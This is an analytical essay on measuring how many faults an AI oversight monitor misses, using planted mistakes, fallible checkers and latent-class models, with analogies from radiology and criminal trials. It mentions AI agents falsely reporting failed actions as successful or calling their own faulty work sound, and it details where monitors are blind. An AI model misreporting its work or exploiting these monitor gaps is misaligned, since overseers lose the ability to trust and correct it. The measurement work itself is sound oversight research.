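An operator can make faulty actions on purpose and submit them to the overseer. This avoids two problems with other methods, since a random sample seldom contains a very rare fault, and a search through all the old logs doesn't show how many faults it missed. The operator knows from the start that the planted actions are faulty, so it doesn't have to wait for mistakes to surface or rely on a detection channel that finds some mistakes more readily than others. If the overseer approves a planted action, the operator stops it before it takes effect.

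### The error-seeding formula

Software testers call this error seeding. They add known bugs to a program, see what share of them a search finds, and assume that the search found the same share of the genuine bugs. For an overseer,

missed = found × (planted − caught) / caught

Here "found" is the number of genuine faults that the overseer flagged and reviewers confirmed. Suppose the operator plants 50 mistakes and the overseer catches 40 of them, while also flagging 120 genuine faults. Then

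missed = 120 × (50 − 40) / 40 = 30

The overseer caught 80% of the planted mistakes, so we estimate that the 120 genuine faults it caught are 80% of a total of 150. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, using tagged fish in place of planted mistakes.

The formula assumes that planted and genuine mistakes are equally hard to catch. If the overseer catches 80% of the planted ones but only half of the genuine ones, it has missed 120 genuine mistakes, four times the 30 that the formula estimates.

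### Planted mistakes that are too easy

People who plant mistakes for a test tend to plant visible ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A test with only visible failures would have been of little use for measuring how well they oversaw the agent.

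Subtle mistakes are hard to plant. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that read transcripts of agents' test runs and look for flaws in the tests, such as an answer the agent could look up. To get more examples, they gave some agents the correct solution in advance. The agents often ignored it and did the work honestly, even when they failed as a result, so the transcripts rarely showed a clear violation. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners almost always flagged the transcript, but these transcripts were much less realistic. On genuine cases of the same flaw, one scanner caught about 70% and the other 42%. The researchers used the synthetic cases only for development and left them out of their performance figures.

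Planted mistakes may also come from only a few templates. If the operator tunes the overseer on those same templates, the measured catch rate may not hold for other kinds of fault. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on a restricted set of unsafe conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of the training data, such as pretending that a failed software call had succeeded. The monitors caught 39% of these failures on average, and 45% with added detectors that flag anything unfamiliar.

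A third danger is that the overseer recognises the test. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, added false claims about code to lists that a scoring model judged. The labels on these claims contained the word "SEED", which the model could have used as a clue. Kwon reran one list with neutral labels and a shuffled order, and the model again rejected all 12 false claims and kept all 35 genuine ones, so the labels did not explain its earlier result.

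The scoring model rejected all 206 false claims in the main study, including those Kwon had designed to be harder. Kwon concludes that a planted item calibrates a judge only for mistakes no harder to detect than the item itself. For a harder test, Kwon took genuine claims and changed one detail in each to make it false. The model rejected all 12 of these too, but half of them described the code as correct, so the model could reject those without reading the code.

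### How rarity affects reviewers

Even perfectly realistic planted mistakes can give the wrong miss rate if the test contains too many of them. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

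The same thing appears to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work. They spread them over nine months, so that cancers made up only about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, and none reported recognising a planted case. Six of them later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, all six radiologists found seven, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

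The two settings differed in more than rarity, since the radiologists in the later session knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them less motivated, because no real patient depended on the result. If so, it can't explain why they did better.

If an overseer has found 120 genuine faults, a miss rate of 12% would imply that it missed about 16 others, and a miss rate of 30% would imply about 51. The operator should therefore scatter planted mistakes thinly through ordinary work. This is slow, because planting 100 mistakes at a rate of one per 200 actions takes 20,000 actions.

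The rarity of each kind of fault also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an operator plants many copies of a fault that almost never occurs in practice, human reviewers will get used to looking for it.

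Planting mistakes can change the miss rate it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, the share of displays with a T rose to 25%, and the students found more of the Ts in the original 250. In a second experiment with two different targets, the improvement was larger for the target that appeared more often in the extra displays.

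Airports in many countries do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Security staff who catch too few must retrain. If the planted pictures also keep staff alert, that is a good reason to use them, but the measured miss rate then applies only while the planting continues.

It's less clear how far any of this applies to AI overseers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention, which have no obvious counterpart in a model. A model that judges each case in a fresh session also has no record of how often faults turn up, but it can respond to what the operator tells it about the fault rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts against company financial statements, one line at a time. Its instructions stated how common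 errors were, and counted each check as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. The model made more checks when the stated error rate was higher.

The model caught 32% of the planted errors with one check per draft, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. An operator who tells an AI reviewer that half the cases in a test are faulty may therefore measure its performance at a level of effort it won't make in ordinary use.

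### How many mistakes to plant

The table shows the 95% interval for an overseer that catches 80% of the planted mistakes, and what it implies if the overseer has also found 120 genuine faults:

| Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Genuine faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 59% to 93% | 9 to 82 |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% | 13 to 61 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 17 to 49 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 23 to 38 |

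The last column understates the uncertainty slightly, because the number of genuine faults that the overseer happens to find also varies by chance.

Mohl and colleagues recommend collecting about 100 confirmed genuine violations, which would measure a catch rate of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. If one transcript in ten contains a violation, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100. Even after sampling flagged transcripts more heavily, the researchers confirmed only 62 violations of the most common kind in their final test and 10 of the rarest. For the rarest kind, the better scanner's estimated catch rate was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. Planting violations makes it easy to reach 100, but evaluators then have to show that the planted cases are realistic.

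The 100 planted mistakes also have to differ from one another, because near-copies make the sample less informative, as clustered faults do in a random sample. If an operator creates 50 mistakes from ten templates, five from each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 give about as much information about the miss rate as 17 independent ones.

Kwon's main experiment shows how this can create an apparent improvement. Kwon planted defects in eight pieces of code and had several versions of an AI reviewer examine each piece three times. A version that read the code twice found the defect in 22 of its 24 runs, while a version that read it once found it in 14. Treating each version's 24 runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the versions were equally good.

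But repeated runs on the same code mostly gave the same result. In 21 of the 32 combinations of code and reviewer, all three runs succeeded or all three failed. Comparing the two versions on each piece of code instead, the one that read twice did better on five pieces and tied on three. If the versions were equally good, one of them would still win all five with probability

2 × (1/2)^5 = 6.25%

This is above the usual threshold of 5%. In a comparison with an outside tool, with 18 defects found against 9, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109 in the same way. Kwon concludes only that eight pieces of code are too few to tell whether the reviewers are equally good. If one version beat the other on 30% to 60% of the pieces and never lost, it would take 12 to 25 pieces to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running each piece more often would not help.

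Kwon also found that two versions with identical instructions for the first reading caught 15 and 20 of 24 defects in that reading. An operator who changes an overseer and sees its catch rate rise by a similar amount should first check how much the rate varies without any change.

### Catch rates for the whole pipeline

Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitoring of internal AI agents with synthetic transcripts, which contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often they reach a human reviewer. The second rate can be lower because later filters can discard flagged transcripts. OpenAI's published comparison of its monitoring with employee reports doesn't provide that second rate either, since employees may notice only obvious cases.

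The difference can be large. Suppose an operator plants 100 transcripts and they pass through the pipeline like this:

| Stage | Transcripts remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 100 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 90 |
| Sent to human review | 60 |
| Escalated by the reviewers | 48 |

The first monitor catches 90% of the planted mistakes, but the overseer as a whole catches 48%. If the overseer had also escalated 120 genuine cases, a 90% catch rate would imply 13 missed cases, and a 48% rate would imply 130. GovAI recommends that companies report both the share of synthetic transcripts that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate.

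GovAI also wants companies to report what fraction of their models' work they monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding its monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents. If the pipeline in the example covered 80% of an operator's traffic, and harmful actions were equally common in the rest, its catch rate across all traffic would be 80% × 48%, or about 38%.

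These monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted, so reviewers may see a transcript too late to prevent harm, even if they escalate it. The catch rates are also informative only if the synthetic transcripts resemble real attacks. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has said that one exercise was in several ways easier for its monitor than real deployment.

### Checking that planted mistakes are realistic

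The operator can begin by comparing the kinds of planted and genuine faults. Suppose the 50 planted mistakes in the first example were 40 crashes and 10 wrong figures, and the 120 genuine faults that the overseer found were 95 crashes and 25 wrong figures:

| Kind | Planted | Caught | Genuine faults found | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 40 | 38 | 95 | 5 |
| Wrong figures | 10 | 2 | 25 | 100 |

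The estimate is now 105 missed faults instead of 30. The overall catch rate of 80% mostly reflected the large number of crashes in the test. The estimate of 100 missed wrong figures is very uncertain, because catching 2 out of 10 planted ones is compatible with anything from about 20 to nearly 1,000 missed. The operator should therefore plant many more wrong figures.

Difficulty is harder to compare. One check is to mix planted and genuine faults and ask people who haven't seen them before to identify which are planted. With 50 of each, guessing would get about 50 out of 100 right. If people get 70 right, the planted faults differ in some way they can detect, and the overseer may detect it too.

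An operator can also plant genuine faults. Some of the cancers that Evans and colleagues planted came from old mammograms that radiologists had read as normal a year or two before someone found the cancer. An operator can show the overseer its old wrong approvals again, with dates and names changed. These faults are realistic, but they include only those that surfaced, and using too many would make the overseer's miss rate look higher than it is, because the overseer has already missed them once.

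If the overseer gives each action a suspicion score, the operator can also compare the scores of planted and genuine mistakes. The genuine ones must include both flagged and approved mistakes in their true proportions, so the operator can use those that reviewers find in a random sample of all actions. Wrongly approved mistakes all score below the flagging threshold, so comparing against them alone would make even realistic planted mistakes look too easy to catch. Comparing against confirmed flags alone would make planted mistakes look too hard. If the planted mistakes score much higher than the genuine ones in the random sample, the overseer probably catches them more often than it catches genuine mistakes.

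## Estimating error when the checker is fallible too

A checker who reviews an overseer's approvals will miss some of the wrong ones and object to some of the sound ones. If the operator knows how often the checker makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for both with simple arithmetic. If those rates are unknown, the operator can still compare several checkers with one another, but the estimate then depends on whether the checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

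### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a second model re-checks 10,000 approvals, of which 100 are wrong. Its sensitivity, the chance that it calls a wrong approval wrong, is 80%. Its specificity, the chance that it calls a sound approval sound, is 98%. It therefore objects to 80 of the wrong approvals and to 2% of the 9,900 sound ones, or 198. That makes 278 objections, or 2.78%, when the true error share is 1%. In general,

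observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 1.0%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator, Youden's J, measures the checker's quality. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that objects to correct approvals as often as to wrong ones.

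The correction works exactly if the two rates are exact. With the same 278 objections, slightly different rates give very different answers:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated error share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 1.00% |
| 70% | 98% | 1.15% |
| 90% | 98% | 0.89% |
| 80% | 98.5% | 1.63% |
| 80% | 97.5% | 0.36% |
| 80% | 97% | −0.29% |

An error of half a point in the checker's specificity changes the estimate by nearly two thirds, while an error of ten points in its sensitivity has little effect. Wrong approvals are rare, so most of the checker's objections (198 of 278) are to sound approvals. Half a percent of the 9,900 sound approvals is about 50, which is large compared with the 80 mistakes the checker correctly found.

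An operator can avoid most of this trouble by having people examine all 278 objections. If they confirm 80, the checker's specificity no longer matters, and dividing by its sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of 80 / 0.8 = 100 wrong approvals. The total would be 114 if the sensitivity were really 70%, or 89 if it were 90%.

However, the checker's sensitivity must be measured on mistakes that got past the overseer, which are harder to spot than faulty actions in general. Suppose there are 50 easy faults and 50 hard ones, and the overseer and the checker each catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The checker's sensitivity across all 100 is 60%. But the overseer approves only 5 of the easy faults and 35 of the hard ones, and the checker finds 15 of those 40, or 38%. Dividing 15 by 60% would give an estimate of 25 wrong approvals instead of 40.

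### Model judges and human labels

Language models now mark other models' answers in many evaluations, and researchers often report the share marked correct as if it were the true score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This judge would score a model at 60% if its true score were 50%, and at 84% if its true score were 90%. The real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24 because the judge's J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

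They recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the judge's error rates estimated from a calibration set of answers that people have also marked. The confidence interval then has to allow for uncertainty in those rates. For an overseer's approvals, let o be the observed share among n approvals, e the error share, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. If the calibration set has m₀ sound approvals and m₁ wrong ones,

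variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − e)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + e² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

When faults are rare, e² is tiny and (1 − e)² is close to 1, so most of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Suppose people label 500 more randomly chosen approvals and find 495 sound and five wrong. A corrected estimate of 1% then has a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, and uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 87% of the variance. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few cases of each kind first, then spending the remaining labels on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

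There are more efficient ways to use the same labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with prediction-powered inference, which never estimates sensitivity or specificity. It takes the share of approvals that the model calls wrong and subtracts the average gap between the model's verdicts and people's on the labelled sample. A tuned version gives the model's verdicts only as much weight, λ, as they deserve:

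estimate = people's share on the sample + λ × (model's share on the other approvals − model's share on the sample)

Their variance formulas give these standard errors for the example:

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.86 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.68 |
| The 500 human verdicts alone | 0.44 |
| Tuned version, λ = 0.27 | 0.39 |

The first two methods do worse than ignoring the model. Even the tuned version only makes the 500 human verdicts about as informative as 635, although the model has read 10,000 approvals. The model adds little because only 1% of approvals are wrong, so even at 98% specificity its 198 false objections outnumber the real errors it catches.

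One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that its calibration set can contain any mix of sound and wrong approvals, even one where half are planted mistakes, as long as the checker's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered methods can be biased when the calibration mix differs from the mix in ordinary use.

### One calibration for two models

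Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model it marks can badly bias comparisons between those models, and even reverse them.

Suppose the operator has measured the checker's sensitivity (80%) and specificity (98%) on approvals by an old overseer with an error share of 1%. A new overseer has an error share of only 0.5%, but it approves longer changes, and the checker's specificity on those is 97%. The checker then objects to 3.4% of the new overseer's approvals. If the operator corrects that figure using the old sensitivity and specificity, the estimated error share is 1.8%, so the new overseer appears much worse than the old one when it is actually better.

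Fiedler measured how far a judge's quality can vary, using exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by two smaller models:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
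| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, a shared calibration produced a negative estimate, with high confidence, of a difference that was actually positive. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch between the models, so the error is greatest when the judge is poor. In one set of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

The remedy is to measure J separately for each model and share a calibration only where the values are close. The confidence interval for the difference must include zero, but that doesn't prove the values are close, because a small calibration set gives a wide interval whatever the true difference. Measuring J for each model also uses up much of the labelling effort that sharing was supposed to save.

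### Several checkers and no known answers

Sometimes nobody can supply correct answers even for a calibration set. Latent-class models treat the truth about each approval as a hidden variable and look for the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. Dawid and Skene described a widely used version in 1979, for several clinicians who assess the same patients. For three models that re-check the same approvals, it works like this:

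1. Start with a guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict on each approval.
2. Estimate each checker's sensitivity and specificity as if the guess were right.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each approval is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the guess, until the numbers settle.

Suppose that at some stage the estimated error share is 1%, and each checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. An approval that two checkers call wrong and one calls sound then has a 77% chance of being wrong. If only one of the three calls it wrong, the chance is 1.7%. Adding up these probabilities across all approvals gives the estimated number of wrong approvals.

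The calculation in step 3 multiplies the checkers' error rates together, so it assumes their errors are conditionally independent. When an approval is wrong, one checker missing the mistake must not make another more or less likely to miss it, and the same must hold for false objections when an approval is sound.

Even then, two checkers' verdicts alone don't determine the error rate. They sort approvals into four groups (both object, only the first does, only the second does, neither does). The four shares add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent, but there are five unknowns: the error share and each checker's sensitivity and specificity.

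| Design | Numbers from the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers, one set of approvals | 3 | 5 |
| Two checkers, two sets | 6 | 6 |
| Three checkers, one set | 7 | 7 |
| Four checkers, one set | 15 | 9 |

Hui and Walter proposed the second design in 1980. It needs two sets of cases, and an operator could use prototypes as one and production changes as the other. The sets must contain different shares of errors, since otherwise the second set adds no new information. Each checker must also have the same error rates on both sets. Fiedler's biology results are a reason to doubt that language models meet this last condition.

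When the two counts are equal, the model will usually fit the data perfectly whether or not its assumptions hold, so a good fit is not evidence that they do. Every solution also has a mirror image that swaps wrong and sound approvals and makes each checker worse than chance. The analyst has to rule out the mirror image by assuming that the checkers are better than chance.

### Judges and juries

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) applied this reasoning to 290 American criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in which the judges told researchers how they would have decided without a jury. Zalman and Norris single out the study because, unlike the others they group it with, it does not rely on known wrongful convictions.

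| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would have convicted | 17.6% | 64.1% |

Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the trials. Chance alone would have produced 62%, since both usually convict. Spencer's simplest estimate assumes that judges and juries are equally accurate and err independently. If each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and so

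a = ½ × [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] = 87%

An accuracy of 13% would produce the same rate of agreement, but Spencer takes the higher value, 87%. He considers it optimistic because judges are probably somewhat more accurate than juries and the two probably share some errors.

To separate false convictions from false acquittals, he needed more information. The judges and jurors had also rated how strongly the evidence favoured each side. He fitted latent-class models to the verdicts and ratings from 271 of the trials and kept two that fitted acceptably:

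| | Fuller model | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Jury verdicts that were correct | 85% | 83% |
| Innocent defendants whom juries convicted | 20% | 25% |
| Guilty defendants whom juries acquitted | 13% | 14% |
| Convictions that were false | 8% | 10% |

The simpler model's estimates are that 28% of the defendants were innocent and, in the terms used for overseers, that the miss rate was 25% and the error share 10%. Out of 1,000 defendants, juries would convict 70 of the 280 innocent ones and about 619 of the 720 guilty ones, so about 10% of the 689 convictions would be wrong.

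Even if the model is right, the 25% has a standard error of seven percentage points and the 10% has a standard error of three. The figures also depend on the choice of model. A third version assumed that the ratings of the evidence add no information about guilt once the verdicts are known. It estimated that juries convicted only 6% of innocent defendants and that 1% of convictions were false. Spencer rejected it because it fitted significantly worse, although one standard criterion for choosing between models slightly favoured it.

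The hidden variable also may not be guilt. The model finds two groups of cases that explain the pattern of verdicts and ratings, and these may partly reflect whether the prosecution had a good case. An overseer's checkers might similarly divide approvals by whether they look suspicious rather than by whether they are wrong.

The trials came from four places that researchers had chosen deliberately, two of them for their high rates of hung juries. Spencer does not generalise beyond these cases and calls the estimates "no basis for action other than future studies".

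### Shared blind spots

Two AI checkers that read the same log can both be misled by it, much as a convincing liar on the witness stand can mislead both judge and jury.

Suppose two checkers are each wrong on 20% of cases, and wrong together on 12%. Each is then wrong alone on 8%, so they disagree on 16% of cases and agree on 84%. The formula for independent checkers turns this into an accuracy of

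½ × [1 + √(2 × 0.84 − 1)] = 91%

The true accuracy is 80%, so the formula understates the error rate by more than half. It implies that both are wrong in less than 1% of cases, when the true figure is 12%. The agreement rate shows only that the average error rate is at least 8%, because one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree.

The operator could correct the estimate if they knew how much of the agreement came from shared errors. Independent checkers with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of cases, so 16 points of the 84% agreement are excess. Subtracting them before using the formula gives the correct accuracy of 80%. Spencer makes the same calculation for the trials, where an excess of 13.7 points would lower the juries' estimated accuracy from 87% to 76%.

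Adding checkers doesn't help if they all have the same blind spot. Suppose an overseer makes 100 wrong approvals, and 40 of them are of a kind that no current model recognises. Three models re-check everything and err independently on the other 60. A latent-class model will classify the 40 as sound approvals and estimate about 60 wrong ones, yet still fit the data well. A fourth or fifth checker with the same blind spot would only narrow the confidence interval around 60. Shared errors can also make the estimate too high. If every checker objects to database deletions without seeing the customer's request for them, the latent-class model will count those sound approvals as mistakes.

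Several recent results suggest that language models share errors. In Fiedler's biology test, both judges did much worse on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen 2.5's, even though the judges came from different companies. A second judge would therefore have offered little protection where the first was weakest, although this doesn't prove that they misjudged the same answers. In the code-review experiment by Yang and colleagues, the best AI agent was worse at finding the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

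Repeated readings by one model are even less independent. If GPT-5.6 Terra's eight readings of Dong's faulty programs had been independent and the programs equally difficult, it would have flagged about 61% of them at least once, twice the share it actually flagged.

An operator can measure shared misses directly by giving both checkers the same 100 planted mistakes. If each misses 20, independence predicts that about four of those misses will be shared. If 12 are shared, the independence formula will underestimate how many mistakes both checkers miss. The test can reveal shared blind spots only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

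Choosing checkers that have different information also helps. A test can expose a fault that everyone who read the code missed, and a person who calls the customer can learn things the log doesn't show.

### Later behaviour as evidence of guilt

Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, do without a second judge altogether. They use something that happens later and is related to a defendant's guilt but not to the court's mistakes. Their equation has the same form as the one behind the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the court in the role of the checker:

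conviction rate = wrongful conviction rate + (1 − wrongful conviction rate − wrongful acquittal rate) × share guilty

Here the wrongful conviction rate is the share of innocent defendants the court convicts, and the wrongful acquittal rate is the share of guilty defendants it acquits. Any acquittal is wrongful in a group where everyone is guilty, as is any conviction in a group where everyone is innocent.

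To find such groups, they used the fines that defendants incurred after their trials. Their data covered 652,746 minor charges that Virginia judges tried without juries, all against people with a criminal record or an earlier arrest. They assumed that nearly everyone with very high later fines was guilty of the original charge. From the acquittal rate among these people, they estimated that courts acquitted about 18% of guilty defendants in traffic cases and 32% to 42% in cases of violence.

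The same approach fails for wrongful convictions, because people with no later fines were clearly not all innocent. Kanaya and Taylor therefore also assumed that the conviction rate rises fastest at the level of later fines where half the defendants are guilty. With this assumption, they estimated wrongful conviction rates of 40% to 70%. For Black men in traffic cases, the estimate would mean that judges convicted 70% of the innocent and 82% of the guilty, a J of about 0.13.

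The authors call these estimates very high and advise against relying heavily on them. They cannot verify the added assumption, and their sample includes only people whose cases went to trial, not those who pleaded guilty or whose cases were dismissed earlier.

The estimates of wrongful acquittals are more credible, but they too require that the court's mistakes have no connection with later fines. A conviction might itself change how someone behaves, for instance. The authors tested this in one county that assigns judges at random, so that chance determined whether a defendant faced a strict one. They estimated that a conviction lowered later fines by 0.08 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.19. The effect looks small, but the test could have missed a moderate one. If judges are simply more likely to convict people who go on to offend more, whether or not they are guilty this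 time, the figures understate how often courts acquit guilty defendants in general, because they come from the group that judges are least inclined to acquit. (The paper calls them upper bounds in this case, but its own inequalities imply the opposite.)

To copy this method, an operator needs later evidence about flagged actions as well as approved ones. User complaints can't provide evidence about blocked actions, because those actions never run, but the other actions in the same session might. Suppose reviewers find sessions in which an agent misunderstood the task so badly that nearly everything it did was faulty. If the overseer approved 40% of the actions in those sessions, its miss rate there is about 40%. That figure applies to other sessions only if their faults are equally hard to notice.

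### Asking the people convicted

A convicted person usually knows whether they committed the crime, so they are the best-informed checker, but they also have a motive to lie. Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway (2018), in *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners*, gave an anonymous questionnaire to 2,846 men entering Pennsylvania's prisons, and 94% responded. About 30% said their latest conviction was wrongful, but many of them objected to an unfair trial or an exaggerated charge. Only 8.2% said they had done none of the things they were convicted of.

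The researchers used earlier convictions to estimate how many of these claims were false. If 10% of convictions were wrong, independently of one another, only one in 1,000 people with three convictions would be innocent of all three. If a larger share deny all three, that suggests some people would deny any conviction.

The researchers allowed the chance of reporting a correct conviction to vary from person to person and looked for the distribution that best fitted the answers. It had three groups:

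- 56% who would accept all their convictions as correct
- 42% who would accept about 70% of them
- 2% who would accept none, however many they had

The evidence for the last group comes from people with long records. Of the 165 respondents with five earlier convictions, five said that none was correct. Each member of the middle group has a 0.3% chance of giving that answer, so the group would produce only about 0.2 such people. A group of 2% who always deny would add about 3.3 more.

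Subtracting 2% from 8.2% gives 6.2%, which Loeffler and colleagues consider an upper bound. The test detects only people who deny every conviction, so someone who admits to three old burglaries but lies about the latest one still counts as innocent. On the other hand, a few people who deny everything may be telling the truth about their latest conviction. The 2% is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.1% to 3.2%, and it comes only from people with earlier convictions.

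The rate varied from 2% for drunk driving to 40% for rape. According to the paper, the dispute in many of the rape cases was probably over whether a crime had taken place, not who committed it. A DNA test can't settle that question, so the 40% figure is hard to compare with the Virginia estimate of 11.6% for sexual assault.

In AI oversight, an operator can similarly ask an agent, after the overseer has approved its work, whether any of it was faulty. Prisoners have a reason to say that the court was wrong, but an agent trained to complete tasks may have learned to say that its work is sound, so its answers are probably biased in the opposite direction. The operator can look for implausible records here too. If re-checks suggest that 2% of approved actions are faulty and faults occur independently, an agent has only about a 2% chance of getting through 200 approved actions without one. If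 far more than 2% of agents with 200 approved actions report a clean record, some of the reports are false.

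## Combining the estimates into a reported range

An operator who uses several of these methods will usually get several different estimates. The first invented overseer, for example, had 10,000 approvals and 300 genuine catches, but suppose the operator doesn't have the table that showed the truth. The operator knows of 60 wrong approvals. Users reported 40 of them, and auditors found 32 by checking the 400 approvals that a second monitor rated most suspicious. Twelve are on both lists. The operator also planted 100 mistakes, and the overseer caught 70. Reviewers re-checked 600 randomly chosen approvals and found 12 wrong.

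### Five estimates of one error share

| Method | Calculation | Wrong approvals | Error share | Probable bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 40 + 32 − 12 | 60 | 0.6% | Too low: leaves out everything still hidden |
| Correction for delay | Kaplan-Meier on the 60 discovery dates | 90 | 0.9% | Too low: leaves out mistakes that never surface |
| Overlap | 40 × 32 / 12 | 107 | 1.1% | Too low: users and auditors both find the conspicuous mistakes |
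| Planted mistakes | 300 × 30 / 70 | 129 | 1.3% | Too low: planted mistakes tend to be easier to catch |
| Random re-check | 10,000 × 12 / 600 | 200 | 2.0% | Somewhat too low: reviewers miss some mistakes |

Some of these biases could be in the opposite direction. The overlap estimate would be too high if auditors mostly found mistakes that users missed, and the planted-mistake estimate would be too high if the planted mistakes were unusually subtle. The re-check estimate would be too high if reviewers objected to sound approvals and nobody checked the objections.

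García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, write that analyses of one question can disagree because they estimate different quantities or because their assumptions fail. The correction for delay estimates a different quantity, since it counts the mistakes that will surface, not all that exist. The estimate from planted mistakes assumes that the overseer catches planted and genuine mistakes at the same rate. That assumption fails if the re-check is right, because the overseer then caught 70% of the planted mistakes but only 300 of 500 genuine ones, or 60%.

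Chance may also explain part of the gap. The 95% interval for the re-check runs from about 1.0% to 3.5%, which includes the estimates from the overlap and the planted mistakes. Only the two lowest estimates fall outside it.

The re-check also gives a miss rate. With 200 wrong approvals and 300 genuine catches, the overseer missed 200 of 500 faulty actions, or 40%. At the limits of 100 and 350 wrong approvals, the miss rate is 25% (100/400) and about 54% (350/650).

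### Why averaging the five is wrong

The five estimates average 117 wrong approvals, or 1.2%. All five are probably too low, so their errors would not cancel out in an average. The first three also use the same 60 discoveries, so an average counts that evidence three times.

Weighting estimates by precision can make the combined estimate less accurate. The overlap estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, against 0.57 for the re-check, so it gets 91% of the weight. The combined estimate is 1.15%, with an interval of 0.8% to 1.5%, which excludes the true value of 2%. The overlap estimate assumes that users and auditors work independently, and its small standard error is no evidence that they do.

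Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, suggest reporting the critical bias, which is the smallest bias that would change the conclusion. If the operator uses the weighted figure to claim that the error share is below 2%, the critical bias in the overlap estimate is about 0.6 points, and the re-check suggests that the actual bias is 0.9. The b-value is the critical bias divided by the standard error of the unbiased estimate, or about 1.1 here. Lin and colleagues recommend combining the estimates in a way that is more robust to unknown bias than precision weighting.

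*Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) cites a result that limits what any formula can gain by combining a randomised trial with possibly biased observational data. Unless researchers already know that the bias is small, an interval that remains valid for any amount of bias can't be much shorter than the interval from the trial alone. The random re-check corresponds to the trial.

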